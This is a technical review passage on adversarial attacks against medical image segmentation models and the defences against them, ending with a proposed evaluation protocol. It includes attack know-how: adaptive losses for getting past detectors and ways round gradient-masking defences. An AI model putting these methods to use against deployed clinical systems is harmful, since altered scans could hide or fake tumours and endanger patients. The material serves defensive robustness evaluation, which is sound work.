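| None | 89.0% |
| Square (black-box) | 82.8% |
| BPDA | 78.1% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 70.6% |
| DiffAttack | 46.9% |

The black-box attack did less damage than the white-box attacks, so the purifier didn't show that warning sign. BPDA, though adaptive, still gave far too high an estimate of accuracy, probably because treating hundreds of denoising steps as if they did nothing is a poor approximation. Kang and colleagues reported accuracy of about 65% for the best defences without diffusion, on a classifier of the same design. The purifier had therefore appeared better than those defences under the earlier attack, but was much worse under DiffAttack.

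Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, list a similar result of 46.8% for the same type of purifier under PGD with averaged gradients. They propose a faster method that first averages the pixels in each small neighbourhood and converts the result to a standard 8-bit image. A diffusion model trained to sharpen images then restores the detail. The name "gradient-free" refers to efficiency, since the method doesn't compute gradients to guide the diffusion model.

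But Dai and colleagues' code for the averaging stage also blocks an attacker's gradients, so in the white-box tests they computed gradients only through the diffusion stage. On CIFAR-10, the basic version of the defence kept 81.2% accuracy under BPDA and 80.9% under PGD with averaged gradients, compared with 92.5% on clean images.

These attacks were only partly adaptive. Averaging is linear and has an exact gradient, so an attacker could rewrite that stage to let gradients through, and use BPDA for the conversion to whole numbers. Averaging also fails to weaken a perturbation that raises a whole patch of pixels by 8 grey levels, because the average inside the patch rises by 8 levels as well. An attack that took the averaging into account would favour such patterns, so 81% may be well above the true worst case.

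All of these purification tests used photograph classifiers. The randomness and long chain of steps would obstruct attacks on a segmentation model in the same way, and 3D scans would add to the computation needed for testing. DiffAttack's extra term pushes the purified image away from the original without favouring any particular mask, so it might need changes to work well in mask-targeted attacks. Purification could also harm patients even without an attack, because a diffusion model trained on few lesions could remove a real one while cleaning the scan.

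### Detecting altered scans

A detector tries to reject altered scans before they reach the segmentation model, and it leaves the model's gradients unchanged. Park and colleagues built a frequency detector for brain MRI. When the spectrum had its lowest frequencies in the corners, the area under the ROC curve was only 0.53, barely better than chance. Moving those frequencies to the centre raised it to 0.98, although this adds no information. This sensitivity to layout is a reason to doubt that the detector would work equally well on other scans.

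False alarms also limit the detector's practical use. Park and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly rejected 5% of clean validation slices. At that rate, it would reject about five slices from a clean 100-slice scan.

The design of the reformer, the network that redraws accepted slices, also mattered. Reformers based on a U-Net improved the segmentation of attacked slices, but some other combinations left a U-Net segmentation model with a lower Dice score than it had without a defence.

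Park and colleagues did not test the system with an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could add the detector's error to the loss of a mask-targeted attack:

```
minimise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε :
    L(θ, R(x + δ), t)  +  λ · max( 0, E(x + δ) − threshold )
```

Here R is the reformer, E is the detector's error in reproducing the spectrum, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Both R and the detector are neural networks, and the conversion to a spectrum is differentiable, so PGD could probably follow the gradients without any special technique. Nobody has reported running this attack on their system, so it is not known whether a perturbation exists that satisfies both terms.

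Detection methods have a discouraging record with classifiers. One of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined was a detection method, and their attack reduced its accuracy to 5%. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten other detection methods in their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

### Why adversarial training is less prone to masking

Adversarial training attacks the model at every update, using the model's own gradients to perturb the training images. Training can lower the loss on these images either by making the model more stable or by making its gradients misleading. It is fairly easy to produce gradients that defeat a single-step attack, but harder to produce ones that defeat an attack that starts from a random point and recomputes its direction many times. Training against the multi-step attack is therefore more likely to make the model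 stable.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues does not cause obfuscated gradients. They list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 47% against perturbations of up to about 8/255, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported under 20-step PGD. The other defence that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients also used a form of adversarial training, but it kept only 15% accuracy against perturbations of up to half that size. A robust accuracy score is more trustworthy when the model has useful gradients, but the model may still not be robust.

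Croce and colleagues likewise say that masking is typically not an issue for adversarially trained segmentation models. Their observation that accuracy falls to zero with a large enough budget supports this, because accuracy that stays above zero is one of the warning signs of masking. But SEA contains no black-box attack, so it could miss masking in a model that is an exception.

Single-step training is the best-known exception, as Wong and colleagues showed when their classifier collapsed under PGD. The DDC-AT results suggest that training on half-clean batches may be another. Single-step training doesn't always lead to collapse under PGD. The UNETR++ that Hanif and colleagues trained against FGSM scored 74.8 under FGSM and 73.8 under PGD. However, it scored lower under PGD than the undefended network did, and the coarse PGD steps may have missed worse perturbations.

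A black-box attack is a natural way to check adversarially trained medical models for gradient masking, because masking leaves a model's decision boundaries almost unchanged. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* notes that perturbations transferred from another model can therefore still succeed. For 3D scans, though, surviving a transferred PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness, since such attacks barely harmed most of the undefended models that Malik and colleagues tested.

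The Square attack would be a better choice. It needs no surrogate model and clearly damaged the undefended ROG's segmentations, although Daza and colleagues found that it took much more computation than the gradient attacks. If Square did more damage than AutoPGD to an adversarially trained model, masking would be a likely cause. They compared individual attacks only on the normally trained ROG, so their results can't show whether Square does more damage after adversarial training.

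## Guarantees that cover every perturbation of a given size

A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a given output, so it holds for every target mask an attacker might choose. Because it doesn't rely on an attack's gradients, gradient masking can't inflate it. It helps only if the stated size is at least as large as the perturbations attackers use, and for segmentation the certified sizes are still far smaller.

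### A vote over noisy copies

The main method for large segmentation models is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for classifiers in 2019. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted it to segmentation with an algorithm called SegCertify. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, segments each copy and takes a vote at every pixel:

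```
segment n₀ noisy copies;  at each pixel, the most frequent class is the candidate
segment n new noisy copies;  at each pixel, count the votes for the candidate
test at each pixel whether the candidate's true share of the vote exceeds τ,
    correcting for the number of pixels
if the pixel passes:  output the candidate
if it fails:          abstain
certified L2 radius for the pixels that pass:  R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)
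```

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75:

```
R = 0.25 · Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.25 · 0.674 = 0.17
```

The guarantee works because a small perturbation barely changes the collection of noisy copies. In any network, a perturbation with an L2 norm of d can lower a class's share of the vote from τ to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − d/σ). The share stays above one half as long as d is less than R, so no other class can win the vote.

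The correction is needed because a 512×512 image requires 262,144 tests. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a pixel, an image could contain hundreds of false passes. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction to limit the chance of even one false pass in the whole image to 0.1%. It ranks the pixels by strength of evidence and applies the strictest threshold to the pixel with the strongest evidence. With 100 copies, a pixel then needs roughly 95 to 97 votes to pass, although τ is only 0.75.

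The guarantee also works in reverse. If a pixel passes on the altered scan and the perturbation was smaller than R, the same class would also have won the vote on the original. This is useful because a hospital may receive only the altered scan.

### How small a radius of 0.17 is

The table compares this radius with the L2 norms of other perturbations, for pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Perturbation | L2 norm | Multiple of the certified radius |
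|---|---|---|
| Certified with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 | 0.17 | 1 |
| ASMA on optic discs, mean | 2.47 | 15 |
| ASMA on skin lesions, mean | 3.88 | 23 |
| 8/255 at every pixel of a 256×256 greyscale image | 8.0 | 48 |
| 8/255 at every voxel of a 128×128×128 volume | 45 | 270 |

An attacker limited to 0.17 could change every pixel of the 256×256 image by a sixth of a grey level, or 28 pixels by the full 8/255. The certificate therefore covers only very faint perturbations and those confined to a few pixels. It doesn't cover the perturbations that Ozbulak and colleagues made with ASMA, or most of those within the usual L∞ budget. Those attacks might still fail, because a smoothed model may withstand much larger perturbations than the method can certify.

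Increasing σ or τ enlarges the radius, but neither can realistically raise it to 2.47. With τ = 0.75, σ would have to be 3.7, almost four times the difference between black and white. With σ = 0.25, the winning class would need a share within 10⁻²² of 100%, and no feasible number of copies could establish that.

Even a modest increase in the certified radius can greatly reduce accuracy. On Cityscapes street scenes at full resolution, Fischer and colleagues certified a mean IoU of 0.59 at a radius of 0.17, with 11% of pixels abstaining. An ordinary model scored 0.81 on clean images. Doubling σ to 0.5 doubled the radius, but mean IoU fell to 0.06 and abstentions rose to 40%. They had trained the network with σ = 0.25, so part of the drop comes from noise stronger than that used in training.

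### Denoising before the vote

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presented the first certified baseline for medical segmentation. As in the group's earlier *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023), a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy before the segmentation model receives it. Diffusion purification uses a similar denoiser but offers no guarantee. The guarantee here comes from the vote, so it would hold even if the denoiser worked badly.

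A diffusion model expects a particular mixture of image and noise at each stage t: the image multiplied by √α_t, plus noise with variance 1 − α_t. The method chooses the stage at which

```
σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t
```

The method then multiplies the noisy copy by √α_t, and the diffusion model removes all the noise in one step. Removing it gradually gave worse results. Laousy and colleagues used an existing denoiser developed for ordinary images and didn't retrain the segmentation models. SegCertify needed a model trained on noisy images, which lowered its Dice score on clean X-rays from 0.97 to 0.91 for the lungs and from 0.93 to 0.84 for the clavicles.

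They used five public datasets: three collections with a total of 1,047 chest X-rays, one with 2,694 images of skin lesions and one with 612 colonoscopy images. They reserved a fifth of each for testing and ran the vote with 100 copies and τ = 0.75. These are the certified Dice scores for ResUNet++, a variant of U-Net, with the lungs, heart and clavicles taken from the JSRT collection of X-rays:

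| Structure | σ = 0.25, R = 0.17 | σ = 0.5, R = 0.34 | σ = 1, R = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Heart | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Clavicles | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Skin lesions | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| *Abstaining pixels, JSRT* | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| *Abstaining pixels, skin lesions* | 3% | 4% | 6% |

The scores for lungs and hearts are high, but the radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest radius allows an average change of only a third of a grey level on a 512×512 X-ray. Changing every pixel of that image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 16.

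The clavicles, the smallest structures in the X-rays, lost most of their score as the noise increased, so the method gives its best guarantees for large organs. On colonoscopy images, Laousy and colleagues report a certified Dice of 0.45, compared with 0.15 for SegCertify in the same setting.

SegCertify did slightly better than the diffusion method on the JSRT X-rays at σ = 0.25, the noise level used in its training, but its performance fell sharply at higher levels. With σ = 1, it abstained on only 1% of pixels in the skin lesion images but missed the lesions, so its certified Dice was 0.00. A certificate guarantees that an output is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that always produced an empty mask would qualify for a certificate of any radius.

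### Blank pixels at the edge of a lesion

Smoothed models abstain most often where two classes meet. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels in Cityscapes and 5.1% of the others. In Laousy and colleagues' examples, the blank areas around the clavicles grow as the noise increases. An attacker who wants to shift a lesion's margin would therefore be targeting the pixels most likely to lack a guarantee.

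A low abstention rate can hide this problem. Suppose a lesion is a disc with a radius of 10 pixels in a 512×512 image. The model certifies everything within a radius of 8 pixels as lesion and everything beyond a radius of 12 as background, but abstains on the roughly 250 pixels in between, or 0.1% of the image. Laousy and colleagues compute certified Dice "ignoring the abstain class". If that means leaving those pixels out of the calculation, this model gets a perfect score of 1.

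But someone still has to decide what to do with the blank pixels before measuring the lesion. If the software gives each one the class with the most votes, the certificate allows any outline between the two circles:

```
smallest area:  64π   =  0.64 × the true area
largest area:   144π  =  1.44 × the true area
```

The certificate rules out a false lesion elsewhere in the image, but not a lesion shrunk to a radius of 8, which is one of the targets used earlier to illustrate the bound on target overlap. It also guarantees an IoU of at least 64/144, or 0.44, with the correct mask, and this value could replace an attack-based estimate of u in that bound. These guarantees apply only to perturbations smaller than R.

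Treating blank pixels as background could also let an attacker shrink the measured lesion without making the model label any lesion pixel as background. Fischer and colleagues state that a certified pixel keeps its output throughout the radius, but their proof shows only that its class keeps winning the vote. A perturbation of size R could lower a lesion pixel's share of the vote from 97% to 89%. Lesion would still win, but with 89 of 100 votes the pixel would fail the test and become blank.

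A hospital could instead ask a doctor to fill in the blank areas. That is safer, but many scans would need it even when nobody had attacked them.

Anani and colleagues reduce abstentions by giving uncertain pixels a broader label, such as "vehicle" when the votes are split between car and truck. This cut abstentions at Cityscapes boundaries from 19.3% to 13.7%. In an abdominal scan, the method could certify a pixel as "liver, including tumours" when the votes are split between liver and tumour. But that label doesn't show whether the pixel is tumour, which is what an attacker would want to hide. In a two-class lesion model, the only broader label covers both classes, so it gives a doctor no useful information.

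### The cost on 3D scans

Laousy and colleagues left 3D scans to future work. Certification is slow even for 2D images. In Fischer and colleagues' experiments, segmenting a street scene normally took 0.5 seconds, while certifying it with 100 copies took 93 seconds, about 30 of them for the statistical tests.

A 3D network usually processes a scan in blocks. *A Comprehensive Review of U-Net and Its Variants* (2025) lists an input of 128×128×128 voxels for a 3D U-Net. A CT scan of 512×512×300 voxels would need 48 such blocks without overlap:

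```
48 blocks × (10 + 100) noisy copies = 5,280 forward passes
```

At half a second per pass, that would take 44 minutes, plus the time for denoising and statistical tests. A radiotherapy department might accept this for a treatment plan, but it would be too slow for an emergency scan. The diffusion method would also need a denoiser for 3D images, or would have to clean each slice separately.

A block has eight times as many voxels as a 512×512 image has pixels, but the larger number of tests raises the strictest requirement only from 97 votes to 98. The size of the radius is a greater obstacle, because an attacker can spread a perturbation over many more voxels.

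### Faster guarantees and weaker ones

Certification is still uncommon in medical imaging. *CalCErt* (2026) describes research on it as recent and mentions one segmentation method, which uses randomized smoothing and diffusion models. *CalCErt*'s own method certifies the reliability of a classifier's confidence.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the vote by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. Their networks are Lipschitz-constrained, which means that the L2 norm of the change in the scores is at most L times that of the perturbation. A pixel with a large gap between its two highest scores therefore needs a larger perturbation to change class:

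```
r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)
```

An attacker has to change all the pixels with a single perturbation. If its L2 norm is ε, the squares of r for the changed pixels can add up to at most ε². Massena and colleagues find the largest number of pixels that could change by adding up these squares, starting with the smallest, until they reach ε². For example, if every lesion pixel had r = 0.02, a perturbation with norm 0.1 could change at most 25 of them.

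They applied this method to polyps in colonoscopy images from the Kvasir-SEG dataset. For an L2 budget of 0.1, it could guarantee only that the model would miss no more than 61% of a polyp's pixels on average. This upper limit rose to 77% at a budget of 0.2 and 87% at 0.3. A real attack might do far less damage, but the guarantees are weak, especially since even the largest budget is about an eighth of ASMA's mean L2 norm on optic discs.

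Robustness also seems to vary widely between images. Massena and colleagues calculate that making the model miss 70% of a polyp would take a budget of at least 0.42 on average, although the average limit already exceeds 70% at a budget of 0.2. Both averages can be right if some polyps are much easier to erase than others.

The method's main advantage is speed. On Cityscapes, with a budget of 0.17, it certified 77% pixel accuracy in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify certified 85%, counting abstentions as errors, but took about 63 seconds. Massena and colleagues also attacked one of their networks on photographs of pets, using ASMA and other attacks. They reported the remaining pixel accuracy, which doesn't measure how closely the masks matched any target.

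Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, offer a weaker guarantee for U-Nets that segment lung X-rays and retinal scans. They draw 8,000 perturbations at random from a chosen set and use the results to calculate a range for each pixel's class scores. If the highest score stays above the others throughout that range, they count the pixel as robust. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of further random perturbations will keep the scores within the calculated ranges. The calculation took an average of 5.6 minutes per lung X-ray and 9.8 minutes per retinal scan.

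This guarantee could be useful against random disturbances such as scanner noise. It offers little protection against an attacker, who searches for harmful perturbations and needs only one from the remaining 0.1%.

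## An evaluation that could separate real from apparent robustness

Certificates for segmentation cover only very small perturbations, so evidence of robustness to larger ones has to come from attacks. When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack missed a harmful perturbation. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof, and argue that readers should assume by default that the defence is not robust.

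The protocol below applies this standard to mask-targeted attacks on scans. It combines published advice, most of it written for classifiers, with new parts for lesions and their margins, and it is untested as a whole. It is only a minimum. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the developers of nearly all of them had already run adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

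### A claim that an attack could refute

"The model is robust" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be:

```
An attacker who knows the model and all its processing,
and who changes each voxel by at most 8/255 of a 400 HU window (12.5 HU),
can erase a liver tumour from the mask in fewer than 5% of patients.
```

This states the attacker's knowledge, limits and goal, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists as the parts of a threat model. The paper also advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can't expect to keep a design secret. A perturbation larger than 12.5 HU would not refute the claim, however much damage it did. The attack should alter the scan file and run the windowing step itself, so that it can't rely on changes that would be obvious in the file.

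### Four kinds of target

The targets should cover the errors an attacker would plausibly want. The thresholds in this table are only suggestions, but testers should set theirs before running any attack so that they can't choose the ones that make the defence look best.

| Target | How to make it | Count as a success when |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion erased | Relabel the lesion as the surrounding tissue | At most 10% of its voxels remain |
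| Margin moved by 1, 3 or 5 mm | Shrink or enlarge the model's outline on the clean scan | The margin moves at least 80% of the intended distance |
| Lesion added | Place another patient's lesion shape in healthy tissue | Dice with the false lesion is at least 0.7 |
| Another patient's mask | Use the model's own mask for that patient's scan | Target overlap is at least 0.8 |

The first three also need a condition that keeps the result believable, such as a Dice score of at least 0.95 between every other structure's outline under attack and its outline on the clean scan. Without this condition, an attack that destroyed the whole mask would count as erasing the lesion.

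Moving the margin shows whether an attacker can cause errors that barely change overlap scores. Suppose a lesion is a sphere with a radius of 10 mm. Moving its margin inwards by 1, 3 or 5 mm leaves 73%, 34% or 13% of its volume. These figures are also the IoU between the original outline and the target. A model whose output didn't change under attack would therefore have a target overlap of 0.73 for the 1 mm shift, so the test has to measure how far the margin moved. Starting from the model's own outline keeps the model's ordinary errors from counting as the attacker's progress. A scan with slices 3 mm apart can't represent a 1 mm shift between slices, so the tester should move the margin only within each slice of such a scan.

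Adding a lesion tests parts of the scan that some attacks ignore, such as the background cubes that Li and colleagues skipped in their pancreas study. This test should include healthy patients. Using another patient's mask as the target makes the results comparable with those of ASMA.

If the model misses a lesion even without an attack, that patient belongs in the clean results. Counting the miss as a successful attack would confuse poor accuracy with poor robustness.

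### The undefended model as a positive control

The undefended model serves as a positive control, like a laboratory sample that should test positive. If such a sample tests negative, the test's other negative results can't be trusted. Likewise, if the attack can't move the undefended model's margin by 5 mm with a budget of 8/255, the defended model's resistance to the same attack isn't evidence of robustness.

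The undefended control should have the same architecture and training scans as the defended model. Malik and colleagues found that transformer-based models were generally more robust than others even without a defence. Comparing a defended transformer with an undefended convolutional network could therefore make an effect of the architecture look like an effect of the defence.

Defences that add another component to adversarial training need a second comparison, with a model that uses adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself.

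A positive control can expose a useless attack, but it can't show that an attack is strong enough to test the defended model. In Halmosi and colleagues' experiments on street scenes, a version of DAG with small steps lowered an undefended model's image-averaged IoU from 51.2% to 5.5%, so it would have passed a positive control. Yet it barely affected the DDC-AT model, which their other attacks broke.

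Zimmermann and colleagues offer a stricter control. They alter the defended classifier so that a harmful perturbation certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds one:

```
for each image x:
    draw random copies of x from well inside the budget, and others on its edge
    keep every layer of the defended network except the last
    train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart
    run the original attack on this new model
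    run a random search with about as many tries as the attack had steps
```

Every copy on the edge of the budget is now a successful adversarial example, so an adequate attack should find one. The random search shows how hard the task is, since an attack's success means little if guesswork also succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

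A segmentation version of the test could plant a whole mask. The tester would pick one perturbation at the edge of the budget and train a new last layer to output the target mask for the scan with that perturbation, and the usual mask for scans with perturbations well inside the budget. The attack would then have to find a perturbation that produces the planted mask. Training such a layer should be possible in a U-Net, whose last layer is linear at each pixel, but a single layer may not be able to separate the two groups at every pixel. The tester would have to leave out scans where it can't.

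### The defended model, with and without its processing

A segmentation system often includes processing steps before and after the network. Daza and colleagues, for example, resampled each volume, clipped its intensities and standardised them before segmentation. For the final predictions on the official test data, they kept only the largest connected piece of each organ and merged very small tumour regions into their surroundings.

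Steps like these can help either the defender or the attacker. Removing small regions could delete a false lesion that an attacker had added. It could also erase what remained of a real tumour that an attack had reduced to a few voxels. The tester should therefore judge success on the final mask that a doctor would receive.

In this protocol, the tester attacks the defended model in two ways. The first attack uses only the network's gradients, and the tester then passes the altered scan through the full system. The second attack includes every processing step, with an approximate gradient for any step that has none. If the second attack succeeds much more often, the system's apparent robustness came mostly from the steps the first attack left out. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automate a similar check in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, flagging each image on which an attack succeeds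 against a simplified copy of the defence but not against the defence itself.

Systems that reject suspicious scans need one more test. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that an attack could pass the planted-example test while ignoring the detector, because the detector rarely rejects the altered images. They therefore also reverse the goal and require the attack to find an example that the detector does reject. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

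### A varied set of attacks

For each patient, target and budget ε, the attack would run as follows:

```
for each targeted loss:
    for each starting point:
        (the clean scan, random points, perturbations found on other models)
        run 300 steps with the budget shrinking from 2ε to 1.5ε to ε
        keep the perturbation within ε that comes closest to the target
run a gradient-free attack and a transfer attack
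record the best result of all these attempts
```

Several losses are necessary because an attack's success can depend heavily on the choice. Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, tested four undefended variants of U-Net on MRI scans of the digestive tract, using an untargeted one-step attack. Their attack used either the loss from training, which combined Dice with focal loss, or binary cross-entropy:

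| Model | Clean Dice | Attack with the training loss | Attack with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, VGG encoder | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| U-Net, ResNeXt encoder | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| U-Net, EfficientNet encoder | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| U-Net++, EfficientNet encoder | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The ResNeXt model looks the most robust of the four with the training loss, but comes third with cross-entropy. A single-step attack is weak, so one with more steps might change the order again.

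Tramèr and colleagues also warn about losses that are poor measures of success, so that even a perfect search could miss the attacker's goal. Averaging cross-entropy over all pixels can cause this problem when the target is an erased lesion. Consider a 256×256 image with a 50-pixel lesion. The model gives the target label a probability of 0.01 at each lesion pixel and 0.99 everywhere else:

```
loss from the lesion:      50 × −ln(0.01)     = 230
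loss from everything else: 65,486 × −ln(0.99) = 658
```

The attack could lower this loss more by raising the model's confidence in the background than by erasing the lesion. One loss should therefore give equal total weight to the pixels that must change and those that must stay the same. Another could ignore pixels that already match the target, as ASMA does. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier targeted attack ignored such pixels only once the model's confidence in the target label had passed a threshold, which should make those pixels less likely to flip back.

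Testers should not choose attacks based only on how well they work against the undefended model. Halmosi and colleagues found that an attack based on cosine similarity tended to work best on undefended models, while the attacks in SEA worked better on the more robust ones.

The gradient-free attack needs enough queries. Daza and colleagues gave the Square attack between 500 and 5,000, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says black-box attacks on photographs can need more than 100,000. The guide also describes the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final labels. It starts from an image that already produces the desired output and moves gradually towards the original. For a mask-targeted attack on a scan, the other patient's scan would be a natural starting point.

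Transfer attacks should use several source models, including the undefended control and another adversarially trained model. Perturbations that fool several models at once are more likely to transfer.

Mistakes in the attack software can also make a model look robust. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD programs in four widely used libraries returned the last perturbation they tried, even if an earlier one had succeeded. AutoAttack returned the original image when it found no adversarial example, as the FAB result on ROG had suggested.

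Compression attacks such as VAFA need a separate test because their perturbations don't fit within a limit on each voxel. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice but says its protection does not transfer to other threat models.

### Checks on the attack

Most of these checks turn the warning signs of gradient masking into tests of a targeted attack:

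| Check | Expected result | Likely problem if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget towards 1 | Success approaches 100% | The attack gets stuck, or the target is impossible |
| Compare one step with hundreds | Hundreds succeed more often | The steps are too large or the gradients mislead |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks, patient by patient | Black-box attacks add very few successes | The model masks its gradients |
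| Double the number of steps | Almost no new successes | The attack stopped too early |
| Add random noise of the same size | Almost no successes | The threshold is too easy, or the scan is unstable |

The large-budget check needs care in a targeted test. A budget of 0.5 can turn every scan into the same uniform grey, so no model can segment them all correctly under an untargeted attack. But a model produces only one mask for the grey image, and it may not be the mask a targeted attacker wants.

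A budget of 1 allows the attacker to replace the scan completely. If the target is the model's own mask for another patient's scan of the same dimensions, that scan is a perfect solution. An attack that can't get close to the target with this budget is not working properly. For an erased or added lesion, no such solution is known in advance, so the large-budget check is less certain.

Pintor and colleagues flag an attack as stopped too early if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total improvement in the loss. They also recommend checking for missing or unstable gradients on a small sample before starting the full run, because either problem would make that run useless.

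### Results for each patient and lesion

The main result should be a curve of target overlap and success rate against the budget, for example at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. A defence that works at one budget can fail just above it, and a result at a single budget can hide this. The curve should start at a budget of zero to show the overlap without an attack. For CT, the tester should also state each budget in HU.

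Other measures catch errors that target overlap misses:

- **Dice for each lesion** prevents a large lesion from hiding the loss of a small one in the same patient.
- **Boundary distance** in millimetres shows whether the margin moved, and by how much.
- **Volume error** shows whether a measurement would change even if the outline looks reasonable.
- **Results by lesion size** show whether the defence protects only large lesions.
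- **Accuracy on clean scans** shows what the defence costs patients whom nobody attacks.

Taking the worst result for each patient before averaging is simple when each patient has a separate score. When mean IoU is pooled over a whole test set, changing the attack on one image changes what the others contribute, so Croce and colleagues had to search for an approximate worst combination of attacks.

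The number of patients limits how strong a conclusion can be. Suppose an attack would succeed in a share p of all patients. The chance that it fails in every one of n test patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

n = 100:   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.03
```

If an attack succeeds in none of 100 patients, its true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. With 300 patients, this upper bound falls to 1%. VAFA's abdominal CT tests used 12 patients, so the bound would be 22% even if no attack had succeeded. It would be 45% for the five prostate scans that Ma and Liang used.

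The calculation must count patients, not slices or lesions, because slices from one patient resemble each other and tend to fail together. The bound applies only to the attacks in the test and to patients like those in the sample. A better attack could succeed in far more than 3% of patients.

### From results to verdicts

A successful attack needs no control, because the altered scan and the false mask prove that the model is vulnerable. Failed attacks need interpretation. The table covers the common patterns:

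| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The attacks hit the target on the undefended model but not on the defended one, and pass every check | Real robustness, for that target and budget |
| Black-box attacks, or attacks that include the processing, succeed where the main white-box attack failed | Masked |
| The attacks miss the target on the undefended model, miss a planted target, or still gain from more steps | Weakly attacked, so no verdict |
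| Average Dice stays high, but lesion, margin or volume results show success | Weakness hidden by the metric |

The table shows invented results for a test on 100 patients with liver tumours, at a budget of 8/255. Model A has had adversarial training, and Model B is an undefended network behind a denoising filter. The first row gives Dice scores, and the other rows give the number of patients in whom the attack succeeded. Where the table doesn't name the attack, it is the white-box attack that includes the processing.

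| Result | Undefended | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour Dice, clean scans | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Tumour erased, white-box attack on the network alone | 97 | 4 | 6 |
| Tumour erased, processing included | 97 | 4 | 71 |
| Tumour erased, black-box attacks | 38 | 1 | 33 |
| Margin moved by 5 mm | 88 | 0 | 64 |
| Margin moved by 3 mm | 96 | 21 | 90 |
| Margin moved by 1 mm | 99 | 83 | 95 |
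| Tumour added, 300 steps | 41 | 2 | 22 |
| Tumour added, 600 steps | 63 | 9 | 40 |
| Another patient's mask | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Model B's apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. Attacking only the network would have erased 6 tumours and placed Model B almost level with Model A, but including the filter in the attack raises the number to 71. The black-box attacks were an earlier sign of masking because they succeeded in 33 patients without using gradients.

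Model A has real robustness against some targets. The attack moved the margin by 5 mm in 88 patients with the undefended model and in none with Model A, so the true success rate of this attack against Model A is below about 3%. But if the four erased tumours were all in the 20 patients with tumours less than 10 mm across, the attack erased the tumour in 20% of those patients and in none of the other 80. Model A would then protect large tumours much better than small ones.

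The usual scores could easily hide its weakness against a 1 mm shift. If the model had outlined a tumour with a radius of 10 mm perfectly, moving the margin inwards by 1 mm would remove 27% of the volume but leave a Dice score of 0.84. Averaging that score with scores of 0.97 for five other structures would give 0.95.

The results for added tumours don't settle whether Model A is robust, because doubling the steps raised the successes from 2 to 9, and they may keep rising with more steps. For Model B, the 40 successes already show that it is vulnerable. The attack with another patient's mask worked on only 6 patients even without a defence, so Model A's perfect record against it is almost no evidence of robustness.

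Model A also loses 0.06 of its tumour Dice on clean scans, which a hospital would have to weigh against the protection.

### The cost in 3D, and a smaller first test

The full protocol would be very expensive on 3D scans. Suppose it has six targets, three losses and four starting points, with 300 steps for each combination:

```
6 × 3 × 4 × 300 = 21,600 steps per patient, at one budget
21,600 × 100 patients × 5 budgets × 3 model set-ups = 32.4 million steps
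```

At one second per step, this would take 9,000 hours on one graphics processor, even if the attack covered only one block of 128×128×128 voxels. Covering all 48 blocks of a large CT scan would take about 49 years.

Testers can save most of this time without weakening the attack. Once an attempt succeeds, they can stop working on that combination of patient, target and budget. The same perturbation also counts as a success at every larger budget, so a search for the smallest successful budget can skip many runs. To erase a lesion, the attack needs to cover only the blocks that affect the lesion's outline. Testers can also run faster attacks first and use slower ones only on patients for whom the faster ones failed. Cutting the number of steps would save time too, but it would weaken the attack and could again make a model look more robust than it is.

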